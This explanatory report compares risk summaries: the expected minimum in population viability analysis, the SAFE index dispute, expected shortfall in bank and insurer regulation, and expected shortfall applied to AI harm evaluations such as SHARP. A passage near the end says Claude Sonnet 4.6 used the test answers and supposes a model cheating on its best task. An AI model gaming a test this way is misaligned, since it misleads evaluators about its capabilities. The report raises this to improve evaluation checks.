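Unstable summaries are hard to estimate, so the expected minimum should do better when data are scarce. McCarthy and colleagues tested this with 160 imaginary species, each a different combination of parameters in the Ricker model. They knew each species' true parameters, so they could work out its true risk by simulation. They then estimated the parameters from only 10, 20, 50 or 100 years of simulated counts and predicted what would happen over the next century.

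With ten years of data, the predicted extinction probabilities were often useless as absolute figures. For a quarter of the species, the middle 90% of predictions spanned about 0.96 or more, so the same species could appear almost certain to survive or almost certain to die out, depending on which ten years the ecologists observed.

The rankings were better, especially with the expected minimum. The researchers measured how well the predicted order of the 160 species matched the true order, with 1 meaning a perfect match:

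| Years of data | Rank correlation, extinction probability | Rank correlation, expected minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Part of this advantage comes from how the true values are distributed. The true extinction probability was about 0 for 68% of the species, so there was little real difference among them to rank. The true expected minimums were spread fairly evenly between 1% and 88% of the starting size. Ecologists could therefore use the expected minimum to distinguish between species with nearly the same extinction probability, but those were mostly species in little danger of dying out within the century.

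The researchers also compared two ways to help each species, raising its growth rate by 5% and raising its carrying capacity by 50%. With ten years of data, they picked the better option for 67% of species using extinction probability and 74% using the expected minimum. Choosing at random would be right about half the time. With 100 years of data, both figures were above 90%. The gap between the two measures is much smaller here than in the rankings.

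As a share of the starting population size, the expected minimum varied more from one simulated data set to another than the extinction probability did, so its predictions were not more consistent in every sense. McCarthy and colleagues point out that probabilities close to 0 or 1 have little room to vary, so a narrow range of predictions can give a false impression of precision. The test also made prediction easier than it would be in the field, whichever measure was used, because it assumed that ecologists knew the right form of model and counted every animal correctly.

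### Eight measures compared

Trouillier, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of population viability measures*, made a broader comparison. They simulated 4,574 virtual mammals, whose body sizes, litter sizes, lifespans and movements covered the range found in real ones. Each species lived on three artificial maps with 5%, 10% or 20% suitable habitat, which made 13,722 scenarios. The researchers ran every scenario 100 times for 100 years and calculated eight measures:

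- the extinction probability;
- the probability of being at or below a chosen size at the end of the period;
- the quasi-extinction probability;
- the average population size at the end;
- the expected minimum population size;
- the mean time to extinction, extrapolated from the average population size and its trend;
- the "intrinsic" mean time to extinction, which allows for the skewed distribution of extinction times;
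- the growth rate.

The extinction probability at 100 years was exactly 0 or 1 in 93.6% of scenarios, so it could separate only the remaining 6.4% from one another. A population at risk can also get a result of 0. If its chance of dying out is 2%, all 100 runs will survive about 13% of the time (0.98^100).

The expected minimum had a similar problem at one end of its scale. It was 0 in more than half of the scenarios, because the population died out in every run. A species that disappears after 10 years therefore gets the same value as one that lasts for 90. The measure can separate populations that are unlikely to die out, as in the test with 160 species, but the time to extinction is more informative for populations that are certain to die out.

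The measures mostly ranked the scenarios alike when neither of the two being compared had hit the end of its scale. In those scenarios, the rank correlations between pairs of measures ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, except in pairs that included the growth rate. The correlation between growth rate and extinction probability was as low as 0.08, partly because a large population can shrink quickly for a century without disappearing.

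Despite the similar rankings, the researchers found no reliable way to convert one measure into another. The relationship between average population size and extinction probability changed with the carrying capacity, how far animals travelled and the amount of habitat. A study that reports only an expected minimum therefore cannot be compared directly with one that reports only an extinction probability.

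Trouillier and colleagues doubt that any single number can rank populations objectively. In one of their examples, one population is more likely than another to go extinct early but also more likely to last a long time. Which is more viable depends on how much weight the reader gives to early and late extinction. They advise researchers to publish the simulated population sizes for every run and year, so others can calculate whichever measure they need.

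They seem to be mistaken when they write, in their summary of advantages and disadvantages, that the expected minimum requires a population-size threshold. They define it as the mean, across runs, of the lowest population size within the assessment period, and neither that definition nor the integral above uses a threshold.

### The dispute over a target of 5,000

Other ecologists tried to measure threat as the distance from a fixed reference level, the minimum viable population, which is the smallest population with an acceptable chance of survival. Shaffer introduced the term in 1981 and required a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 years (Flather, Hayward and colleagues, 2011, *Minimum viable populations*). He chose these figures "tentatively and arbitrarily", and later researchers more often accepted a 5% risk of extinction over 50 to 100 years.

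Calculating the minimum for a species takes years of field data, which conservationists usually lack. Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007) therefore collected published estimates for 212 species, adjusted them to a common standard, and found a median of 4,169 individuals. Traill, Brook and colleagues (2010) concluded in a later review, *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world*, that populations need thousands of individuals to survive, not hundreds, and recommended a target of at least 5,000 adults.

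Clements and colleagues (2011), in *The SAFE index*, turned this target into a continuous score. SAFE stands for "species' ability to forestall extinction", and the formula is

SAFE = log₁₀(N) − log₁₀(5,000),

where N is the total population of the species. A score of 0 means that the species is at the target, and −1 means that it has a tenth of the target. The Asian elephant, with about 41,410 animals, scored 0.92, and the tiger, with about 3,062, scored −0.21. The Red List, the standard international register of threatened species, placed both in the category "Endangered". Clements and colleagues argued that a continuous "distance from extinction" would show such differences within a category.

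Three groups of critics replied in the same journal. In *The SAFE index is not safe*, Akçakaya, Mace, Gaston and colleagues (2011) objected that the index measures only how far a population is from 5,000 and ignores whether it is shrinking, fluctuating or fragmented. They concluded that the index is incomplete if it uses a general target, and that calculating a target for each species would make it redundant, because researchers could use the same data to estimate extinction risk directly.

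They also questioned the evidence for it. Clements and colleagues had shown that SAFE scores are much better than loss of historical range at predicting whether the Red List classifies a mammal as threatened. SAFE scores explained 59% of the deviance (a measure of variation), compared with 17% for range loss. Since this test uses the Red List as the correct answer, it cannot show that SAFE improves on the list. Some agreement was also expected because population size is one of the list's criteria.

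McCarthy, who had helped propose the expected minimum, was among the critics. McCarthy, Garrard and colleagues pointed out that if every species has the same target, the score is just another way of writing N. Changing the target moves all scores by the same amount, which preserves the ranking but changes which species fall below zero. For mammals, Clements and colleagues gave a range of 2,261 to 5,095 for the target. The tiger scores +0.13 with the lower figure and −0.22 with the higher one. Although the index is continuous, its most noticeable feature, the sign, still depends on a cutoff.

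The figure of 5,000 was disputed. Flather and colleagues reexamined the data behind it and found 52 species with more than one estimate. Nine estimates for the grizzly bear ranged from 395 to 44,259, even after the adjustment to a common standard. Across the 52 species, the highest estimate was typically about 15 times the lowest, and for 22 of them the range did not include 5,000. Population size alone can also be a misleading guide to extinction risk. The passenger pigeon died out after numbering 3 to 5 billion, while the Puerto Rican parrot had been increasing for decades with fewer than 100 mature birds.

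Brook, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) replied in *Minimum viable population size* that they had never claimed a universal threshold. They defended 5,000 as a rule of thumb for the many species without enough data for a proper model, and noted that Flather and colleagues also suspected that long-term survival takes thousands of individuals. The inventors of SAFE similarly wrote in *Better SAFE than sorry* that they had meant the index to accompany the Red List, not replace it. They had checked the Red List assessments of 1,370 threatened mammals and 1,288 threatened birds, and none relied entirely on a population model.

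The critics have the stronger case against SAFE as a measure of risk, because it uses a single population count and, unlike the expected minimum, does not account for how the population might change. But the defenders are right that an index requiring a good simulation is of little use where nobody can build one.

Analysts can disagree even about a well-studied species. *Biological and Sociopolitical Sources of Uncertainty in Population Viability Analysis* (Carroll, Lacy and colleagues, 2019) compared two recovery plans for the Mexican wolf that used similar data and methods. A 2013 draft called for 750 wolves in the United States, and the 2017 plan called for 320. The first analysis used a pairing rate of 50% of adult females per year, and the second used 77.6%. This assumption and the effects of disease accounted for 40 to 46% of the explained difference between the two sets of results.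 Another 20 to 31% came from policy choices, such as how many captive wolves to release. The two plans also differed in how much risk they accepted. Changing the summary measure would not have settled that disagreement, because a recovery plan has to state how many wolves are enough.

### From populations to portfolios

A fall in an investment's value, like a fall in a population's size, can do damage before the end of the period, even if it is later reversed. Thompson and McCarthy (2008), in *Alternative measures to value at risk*, therefore applied their measure to finance. The usual measure in finance was value at risk (VaR), the loss at a chosen quantile, which they define by the portfolio's value at the end of the period. They proposed the expected minimum portfolio value, which is the average, over possible futures, of the lowest value the portfolio reaches during the period.

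Thompson and McCarthy derived formulas for lognormal returns, the same assumption as in the population example above. If a portfolio starts at $100 and the logarithm of its value follows Brownian motion without drift, with s = 0.2 over one year, its expected minimum value is about $86. It has about a 7.5% chance of ending the year below $75, but about a 15% chance of falling below $75 at some point during the year. An investor who might have to sell during the year, or who has borrowed against the portfolio, would care about the second figure. Thompson and McCarthy called their measure complementary to VaR, since each describes something the other leaves out.

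In both ecology and finance, the expected minimum averages over all futures, so mild dips can outweigh rare disasters. *Intra-Horizon Expected Shortfall and Risk Structure in Models with Jumps* (Mathys, Farkas and Vasiljević, 2020) also uses the lowest point in the period but averages only the worst futures. Its formula contains an integral much like the one above, limited to the most severe cutoffs. In the population example, the lowest sizes in the worst 5% of futures average about 10% of the starting size when s is 1 and about 31% when s is 0.5. Halving s triples this average but raises the ordinary expected minimum by only a third.

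## What does expected shortfall measure, and how have banks and insurers used it?

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average of the worst outcomes, so mild outcomes cannot outweigh severe ones, unlike in an expected minimum. The tail level determines which outcomes are included. At a 95% tail level, ES averages the worst 5%. Researchers in finance proposed ES as an alternative to value at risk (VaR), the loss at a chosen quantile.

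### The tail beyond a quantile

Let L be the loss and α the tail level. VaR is the quantile at share α:

VaR(α) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ α.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain that a bank's 95% VaR is the least it loses in the worst 5% of cases, while its 95% ES is what it loses in those cases on average. Two portfolios can therefore have the same VaR and very different losses beyond it. ES takes in those losses because it averages VaR over every tail level from α upwards:

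ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1.

We can also read ES off the exceedance curve. The amount by which a loss exceeds VaR is the length of the stretch from VaR to L, or zero if L is smaller. By the same argument as for the expected minimum, the average of this excess is the area under the exceedance curve beyond VaR. That average covers all outcomes, though, and only the worst 1 − α of them belong to the tail, so we divide the area by 1 − α:

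ES(α) = VaR(α) + 1/(1 − α) × ∫ P(L > x) dx, with x running from VaR(α) upwards.

Here are the results for the two invented models from the first section at a tail level of 80%, with capability scores in place of losses:

| | VaR | Area beyond VaR | Area divided by 0.2 | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 58.5 |
| Model B | 20 | 11.6 | 58 | 78 |

With ten tasks, the worst 20% are the two highest scores, so ES is 58.5 for model A (the mean of 58 and 59) and 78 for model B (the mean of 61 and 95). Model A looks more dangerous by VaR, and model B looks more dangerous by ES. Model B's VaR would still be 20 if its two highest scores were 21 and 22.

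ES needs no cutoff on the score scale, but it does need a tail level, and this choice can also change the ranking:

| Tail level | ES, model A | ES, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the mean) | 34.7 | 25.6 |
| 50% | 49.4 | 42.2 |
| 60% | 53.0 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 57.3 | 58.7 |
| 80% | 58.5 | 78.0 |
| 90% | 59.0 | 95.0 |

From 90% upwards, ES is just the highest score, because ten results contain no finer detail about the tail.

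### Why the exact definition matters

The common description of ES as the average of all losses at or above VaR is correct for a continuous distribution but can be badly wrong with few data. Three of model A's scores are at or above its VaR of 55, and they average 57.3. Model B has four scores at or above its VaR of 20, because two tasks tie at 20, and they average 49. The ranking reverses because this calculation averages the worst 30% of model A's results and the worst 40% of model B's, when it should average the worst 20% for both.

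Averaging only the scores strictly above VaR happens to give the right answers here, but it fails at other tail levels. At 85%, the tail is the worst 15% of ten results, or one and a half results. For model B, that means all of the 95 and half of the 61, so ES is (95 + 0.5 × 61) / 1.5 = 83.7. Model B's VaR is 61, and 95 is the only score strictly above it, so averaging only those scores would give 95.

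Acerbi and Tasche's solution is to start with everything at or above VaR and then subtract the surplus. In terms of losses, with v for VaR(α), their formula is

ES(α) = [E(L × 1[L ≥ v]) − v × (P(L ≥ v) − (1 − α))] / (1 − α),

where 1[L ≥ v] equals 1 if the loss is at least v and 0 otherwise. For model B, the four scores contribute (20 + 20 + 61 + 95) / 10 = 19.6. They make up 40% of the results, which is 20 percentage points too many, so we subtract 20 × 0.2 = 4. Dividing the remaining 15.6 by 0.2 gives 78.

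With this definition, ES changes smoothly with the tail level. If we raise the level from 80% to 81%, model B's VaR jumps from 20 to 61 and the average at or above VaR jumps from 49 to 78, but ES rises only from 78 to 78.9. An evaluator still has to choose a tail level, but a slightly different choice cannot change ES abruptly.

The literature uses several names for ES, including conditional value at risk (CVaR) and tail value at risk (TVaR). Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that ES is identical to CVaR, which other researchers had defined as the lowest value that

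s + E[max(L − s, 0)] / (1 − α)

takes as s varies. The lowest point occurs when s is VaR. For model B at 80%, every s from 20 to 61 gives 78, since no scores lie in between. This makes ES independent of how we define the quantile. VaR does depend on it: some definitions use the upper end of such a gap instead of the lower, which would make VaR 58 for model A and 61 for model B and reverse their order. The name "tail conditional expectation", on the other hand, often refers to the average at or above VaR, so a reader has to check the formula.

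### Coherence

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure "coherent" if it has all four. Here, ρ(L) denotes the risk of a loss L, expressed as an amount of capital.

- Monotonicity: if one portfolio never loses more than another, its risk is no higher.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two portfolios together is at most the sum of their separate risks, ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂).
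- Positive homogeneity: doubling every position doubles the risk.
- Translation invariance: adding an amount of cash a lowers the risk by a, so ρ(L − a) = ρ(L) − a.

VaR has three of these properties but lacks subadditivity, as an example with two independent loans shows. Each loan has a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. A single loan has a 96% chance of no loss, so its 95% VaR is 0. Together, the loans have only a 0.96² = 92.16% chance of no loss, so their VaR is 100. The worst 5% of outcomes for one loan consist of a 4% chance of losing 100 and a 1% chance of losing nothing, so its ES is 80. For both loans, the worst 5% consist of a 0.16% chance of losing 200 and a 4.84% chance of losing 100, so their ES is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2.

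| | One loan | Sum of the two separate figures | Both loans together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 95% ES | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |
| Average at or above VaR | 4 | 8 | 102 |

A bank that sets aside capital for each loan based on that loan's VaR would set aside nothing for either loan. VaR can also rise when a bank diversifies. If the bank lent all 200 to one borrower, its VaR would be 0 and its ES 160. Splitting the money between the two borrowers raises VaR to 100 but lowers ES to 103.2. The last row of the table shows that the faulty definition of ES fails in the same way as VaR.

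ES is always subadditive. If we simulate 1,000 outcomes for two portfolios and pick the 50 with the largest combined loss, neither portfolio can lose more in total across those 50 than it does in its own worst 50. The average combined loss in those 50 outcomes is therefore at most the sum of the two portfolios' average losses in their own worst 50.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001) consider these properties so basic that they refuse to call VaR a risk measure. Their case is strong for banks, which add up losses from different desks and branches, but weaker for AI evaluations, because the sum of a score of 61 on one dangerous task and 95 on another has no clear meaning. For capability scores, the better reason to prefer ES to VaR is that ES depends on how high the highest scores are.

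### Market risk rules for banks

The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, writes capital standards that national authorities turn into law. In 1996 it chose VaR for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices, and banks came to calculate it at a 99% tail level over ten days. After large trading losses in the financial crisis, the Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing VaR with ES on the grounds that ES "better captures" tail risk. According to Mondaq's *Basel Committee issues consultative document on review of trading book capital requirements*, the committee attributed the use of VaR largely to historical precedent and industry practice. The committee issued the new standard in 2016 and replaced it in 2019 with *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, which kept ES for banks that use their own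 models.

The version in effect since January 2023, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, sets the tail level at 97.5%. This may look like a relaxation from 99%, but the two figures apply to different measures. Acerbi and Székely (2014), in *Back-testing expected shortfall*, point out that 97.5% ES is about equal to 99% VaR if losses follow a normal distribution, and higher if the tails are heavier. We can work out the difference from their figures for the Student t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails when it has fewer "degrees of freedom":

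| Degrees of freedom | How far 97.5% ES is above 99% VaR |
|---|---|
| 100 (close to normal) | less than 1% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 3 | 11% |

Even the largest of these differences is modest, and other parts of the standard can change a bank's capital requirement much more. Banks start with the loss over ten days, then adjust for how long they must assume each position takes to sell, which ranges from 10 days for shares in large companies to 120 days for some credit products. If that time is 60 days for everything in a portfolio, the bank multiplies its ten-day ES by √6, or about 2.4.

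Banks also have to calculate ES as if markets were under stress. They look for the 12 months since at least 2007 in which their current portfolio would have lost the most. As some market data do not go back that far, they first calculate stressed ES from a smaller set of prices and rates, and then scale it up:

ES = stressed ES, smaller set × (current ES, full set / current ES, smaller set),

with the ratio never lower than 1. If the three figures are $300 million, $120 million and $100 million, the result is $360 million.

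Finally, the committee limits how much banks can benefit from diversification because, even with a subadditive measure, it does not fully trust the correlations in their models. A bank calculates one ES for its whole portfolio and separate ones for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads, then averages the first figure with the sum of the others. If the whole portfolio has an ES of $100 million and the separate figures add up to $160 million, the bank uses $130 million.

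The change to ES is also incomplete. The Basel Committee kept VaR, at a tail level of 99.9% over one year, for the risk that a borrower or bond issuer defaults, which is the kind of risk in the loan example. If bonds default independently and each has a 0.05% chance of default, the 99.9% VaR is zero for one or two bonds, but for three it is the full loss on one bond.

Banks also don't follow the same rules everywhere. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* compares the EU, the UK and the US and describes the implementation as "fragmented".

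### Insurers

Insurers in the EU still use VaR. Solvency II requires them to hold enough capital to cover their 99.5% VaR over one year, a loss they should exceed only once in 200 years. The Swiss Solvency Test uses 99% ES over one year instead. For normally distributed losses, the two requirements are close, at 2.58 and 2.67 standard deviations. With a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the Swiss requirement is about 20% higher.

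The gap can be much wider for a single rare disaster. If an insurer's only risk is a 0.4% chance per year of an earthquake that costs it $1 billion, its 99.5% VaR is zero. Its 99% ES is $400 million, because the earthquake accounts for two fifths of the worst 1% of outcomes.

Actuaries in the US and Canada call ES the conditional tail expectation (CTE) and add the tail level to the name. CTE 70, which US rules use for reserves on variable annuities and some life insurance, is the average of the worst 30% of scenarios. With 1,000 simulated scenarios, an actuary averages the 300 most expensive. A tail this wide includes many moderately bad outcomes, which suits reserves because insurers hold separate capital for extreme ones.

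### Scarce data and extreme results

Critics object that ES needs more data than VaR, because it depends on the few losses far out in the tail. How much more depends on the shape of the tail. With n independent observations, the approximate variance of each estimate is

- for VaR: α(1 − α) / (n × f(v)²), where f(v) is the probability density at VaR;
- for ES: [Var(L | L > v) + α(ES − v)²] / (n(1 − α)).

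From these formulas we can calculate the typical error with 1,000 observations, as a share of the true value:

| | Normal losses | Student t losses, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 95% VaR | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| 95% ES | 3.8% | 10.6% |
| 99% VaR | 5.1% | 11.7% |
| 97.5% ES | 4.3% | 14.3% |

For normal losses, ES is no harder to estimate than VaR. With the heavy tails, 95% ES needs about 2.7 times as many observations as 95% VaR for the same relative precision. Basel's choice of a lower tail level for ES reduces this ratio to about 1.5. The objection that ES is harder to estimate is therefore right for heavy tails, but that is also where VaR leaves out the most.

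When a bank has too few price observations to model a risk, the Basel Committee requires it to use a stress scenario at least as cautious as the ES calculation, rather than estimate ES from the sparse data. If the supervisor rejects the scenario, the bank must assume the maximum possible loss.

ES is also sensitive to individual extreme results. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, discuss other researchers' proof that subadditivity conflicts with robustness, if robustness means that one extra data point cannot change the estimate much. They reply that very large losses in finance and insurance are real events, not measurement errors, and that insurers may record large claims more accurately than small ones. They prefer to define robustness in terms of small errors across the whole distribution, and ES meets that definition.

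This reply is weaker for AI evaluations, where an extreme score can be an error, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the test answers. If model B had cheated on its best task and evaluators corrected the score from 95 to 20, its 80% ES would fall from 78 to 40.5, while its VaR would stay at 20. Evaluators who report ES therefore need to check the highest-scoring attempts most carefully.

### Can anyone score a forecast of expected shortfall?

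A more technical objection concerns "elicitability", which has nothing to do with the elicitation of a model's abilities. Imagine that several forecasters each predict a number, and we want to score them against the actual outcomes so that whoever gives the true value has the lowest expected penalty. If such a scoring rule exists for a quantity, that quantity is elicitable. For the mean, the squared error works. For VaR, the rule is

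penalty = (1[x ≥ L] − α) × (x − L),

where x is the forecast. For one of the loans above, with a 95% tail level, a forecast of 0 has an expected penalty of 0.04 × 0.95 × 100 = 3.8. A forecast of 100 has an expected penalty of 0.96 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.8, so the true VaR of 0 does better.

Gneiting proved in 2011 that no such rule exists for ES. The loan helps to show why. Its 95% ES is 80, and so is the ES of a contract that is certain to lose 80. If such a rule existed, a forecast of 80 would have the lowest expected penalty for both. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two we hold. A forecast of 80 would still have the lowest expected penalty before the toss, because it has the lowest whichever way the coin lands. But before the toss we have a 2% chance of losing 100 and a 50% chance of losing 80, so the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is (0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 80) / 0.05 = 88, and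 the rule would favour the wrong forecast.

Banks use the term backtesting for checking forecasts against outcomes. One approach to backtesting compares the forecasting errors of two models. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) argues that this approach cannot work for ES because no function exists to define the error. That claim is narrower than the conclusion of some researchers that nobody could backtest ES forecasts at all.

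The problem disappears if forecasters have to state VaR and ES together. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give a whole family of scoring rules for the pair. The coin toss is no longer a counterexample, because the loan has a VaR of 0 and the contract a VaR of 80, so the two pairs differ. If ES is positive, a simple rule of this type for a VaR forecast v and an ES forecast e is

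penalty = [v + max(L − v, 0) / (1 − α)] / e + ln e.

The average of the expression in square brackets is lowest when v is the true VaR, and that lowest average is the true ES, as in the definition of CVaR above. The expected penalty is then ES/e + ln e, which is lowest when e is the true ES. For the loan, with v = 0, the expected penalty is 5.43 for an ES forecast of 60, 5.38 for 80 and 5.41 for 100.

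Acerbi and Székely argue that the debate over elicitability has little to do with regulation. A scoring rule helps a bank choose the best of several models that forecast the same losses, whereas a regulator must decide whether one bank's model is good enough. They note that regulators test VaR by counting how often losses exceed it, and have never used its elicitability.

Fissler and colleagues think regulators should also compare models. They simulated 250 days of returns whose expected value changed daily, and repeated this 10,000 times. One forecaster knew each day's expected value and the other knew only the long-run distribution. Traditional tests tended to accept the second forecaster's forecasts, which were correct given the information behind them, even though a better method was available. Fissler and colleagues propose tests that compare a bank's model with a standard one. Under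 the stricter version, the bank has to show that its own model is better.

### What Basel still backtests

Although ES now determines much of a bank's capital for market risk, the backtests still use VaR. Under the backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank compares its one-day 99% VaR with its actual and hypothetical results for each of the past 250 trading days. The hypothetical result is what the bank would have gained or lost if it had not traded that day. Each loss above VaR counts as an exception. The bank counts exceptions separately for actual and hypothetical results and uses the larger count.

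| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier for capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5–9 | Amber | 1.70–1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank from using its model. An individual trading desk with more than 12 exceptions at 99%, or more than 30 at 97.5%, has to switch to the standardised approach, a formula set by regulators.

These zones are cutoffs, so chance can put a model in the wrong one. A correct model should have 2.5 exceptions on average. If the days are independent, it will have five or more about 11% of the time and fall outside the green zone. A model whose losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should will have four or fewer about 44% of the time and stay in the green zone.

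The count also leaves out the size of the losses. A bank with four exceptions gets the same multiplier whether it lost slightly more than its VaR or ten times as much. Acerbi and Székely propose three tests that take size into account. The easiest to apply adds up the losses on exception days, each divided by the ES forecast for that day:

Z = 1 − (sum of L/ES over exception days) / (T(1 − α)),

where T is the number of days. Z averages zero if the model is correct, and falls below zero if the model understates the risk. Take 250 days, a tail level of 97.5% and an ES forecast of $10 million every day. We would expect 250 × 0.025 = 6.25 exceptions. If there are six and they average $20 million, the count looks normal, but Z is 1 − 12/6.25 = −0.92. Acerbi and Székely suggest −0.7 and −1.8 as the boundaries of the amber and red zones, so this bank would be in the amber zone.

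In one of their simulations, the bank's model assumed nearly normal tails, while the real losses had much heavier tails but the same 97.5% VaR. A test based on the average size of the exceptions detected the problem 92% of the time, compared with 34% for the standard count of exceptions. The formula for Z above detected it only 39% of the time, because it combines size with frequency and works best when losses are larger overall. No single test did best in every simulation.

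ES can also be tested by counting exceptions. Emmer and colleagues suggest replacing ES with four quantiles, which for a tail level of 97.5% could be 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375%. For normal losses, the average of these quantiles is about 6% below the true ES. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) develops tests that use several VaR levels at once. In 250 days, though, even a correct model would have only one or two exceptions at the 99.375% level, so a year of data contains little evidence about the far tail.

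None of these methods checks the exact figure that determines a bank's capital. That figure describes losses over periods of 10 to 120 days in a market crisis, and banks cannot observe enough independent periods like that. In comments published with the 2014 article, Acerbi said he knew of no backtest for VaR or ES that could handle several time horizons at once. For default risk, the Basel Committee accepts that standard backtesting cannot directly validate a 99.9% VaR over one year, and asks banks for stress tests and sensitivity analyses instead.

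## Can expected shortfall be estimated from tests of AI models?

Expected shortfall (ES), the average of the worst outcomes, is easy to calculate from any list of scores. Collecting enough bad outcomes for a reliable average is harder, and evaluators first have to decide what counts as an outcome. For language models, they can average the worst few percent of results across many prompts or across many outputs to the same prompt, which vary because models generate text partly at random.

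The two averages can differ greatly. Suppose one model always scores 100 on 1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 100 on 1% of its outputs to every prompt and 0 otherwise. If we score each prompt by its average output, the worst 1% of prompts average 100 for the first model and only 1 for the second. If we instead pick one prompt at random and average the worst 1% of its outputs, the result is usually 0 for the first model and 100 for the second.

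Most published work on such tails concerns harmful outputs, such as biased answers or help with a request that the model normally refuses, rather than dangerous capabilities. The same statistics work for capabilities, because they require only a number for each output, whether it measures harm or ability. However, capability tests often produce too few outputs. The methods below use hundreds or thousands, while AISI gave each model only ten long attempts at its simulated network attack. The choice of prompts is also harder to justify for capabilities. A study of everyday harm can use the mix of prompts that ordinary users write, but an attacker picks whichever task and wording work best.

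### SHARP

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used ES as their main measure of harm. They had 11 models each answer 901 socially sensitive prompts once. Three AI judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability, without seeing which model wrote it. Each rating became a score from 0 to 1, where higher means more harm.

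For each type of harm, the researchers combined the three judges' scores x₁, x₂ and x₃ as

h = 0.2 × ln[(exp(x₁/0.2) + exp(x₂/0.2) + exp(x₃/0.2)) / 3],

which gives extra weight to the most severe judge. Scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.4 but combine to 0.6. They then merged the four types of harm into one "log-risk" per answer:

L = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − ln(1 − h₃) − ln(1 − h₄).

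An answer with harm scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 has a log-risk of 1.78. A tiny constant inside each logarithm keeps the log-risk finite when a score reaches 1. Finally, the log-risk was averaged over the worst 5% of prompts for each model.

| Model | Mean log-risk | ES at 95% | 95% interval for ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.157 | 1.689 | 1.31–2.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 3.15–3.83 |
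| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 3.30–4.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 3.48–4.27 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 3.34–4.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 4.07–4.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 | 4.95–5.61 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 5.11–6.49 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 | 5.28–6.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.934 | 6.65–9.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 6.89–10.17 |

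In the results of Abhishek and colleagues, the mean and ES put the 11 models in the same order, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is slightly safer than Gemini 1.5 Pro by the mean and less safe by ES. These results don't support their conclusion that worst-case harm is "largely invisible" to evaluations based on means. One reason the two metrics agree so closely is that the worst prompts also make up much of the mean. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the worst 5% of prompts account for 43% of the mean.

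### Does the reversal survive the uncertainty?

The worst 5% of 901 prompts is only about 45 prompts. Abhishek and colleagues average all results at or above the value at risk. This definition can go wrong with few data, but here it only means averaging 46 prompts instead of 45.05.

The intervals in the table show the uncertainty in ES, estimated with a bootstrap. Each repetition draws 901 prompts at random from the original 901, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates ES. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from 10,000 repetitions. The intervals for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap heavily, but models with overlapping intervals can still differ, so an interval for the difference in ES would be a better test.

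Abhishek and colleagues publish such intervals for six close pairs, but not for this one. We can approximate this pair's interval from the two ES intervals, which extend about 0.34 and 0.47 to either side of their midpoints. If the errors are independent, the interval for the difference extends √(0.34² + 0.47²) ≈ 0.58 to either side of the observed gap of 0.28, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.30 to 0.87.

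Both models answered the same prompts, so their errors might be positively correlated, which would narrow the interval. But the interval would have to shrink by about half to exclude zero, and for the six published pairs, the actual intervals are at most 11% narrower than this approximation gives. The reversal is therefore not established. The order by mean isn't established either, because the means are 0.014 apart and each is uncertain by about 0.06.

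The paper also gives an example of a "decision flip", in which two models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat, have similar means but different ES. But the two rank seventh and eighth by both measures, and the interval for their difference in ES includes zero. ES still separates many models, as the interval excludes zero for 44 of the 55 possible pairs. The paper sensibly recommends sorting models into tiers instead of relying on an exact ranking.

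### Judges and scales

Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the 11 tested models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked safest. A judge might give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Abhishek and colleagues removed one judge at a time and compared the rankings. Removing GPT-5.1 left the order unchanged, and removing either of the other judges reversed the order of three of the 55 pairs of models. This suggests that no single judge determines the ranking, but the comparison cannot reveal a bias that the judges share. The researchers did not compare the scores with human ratings and left a test with entirely separate judges to future work.

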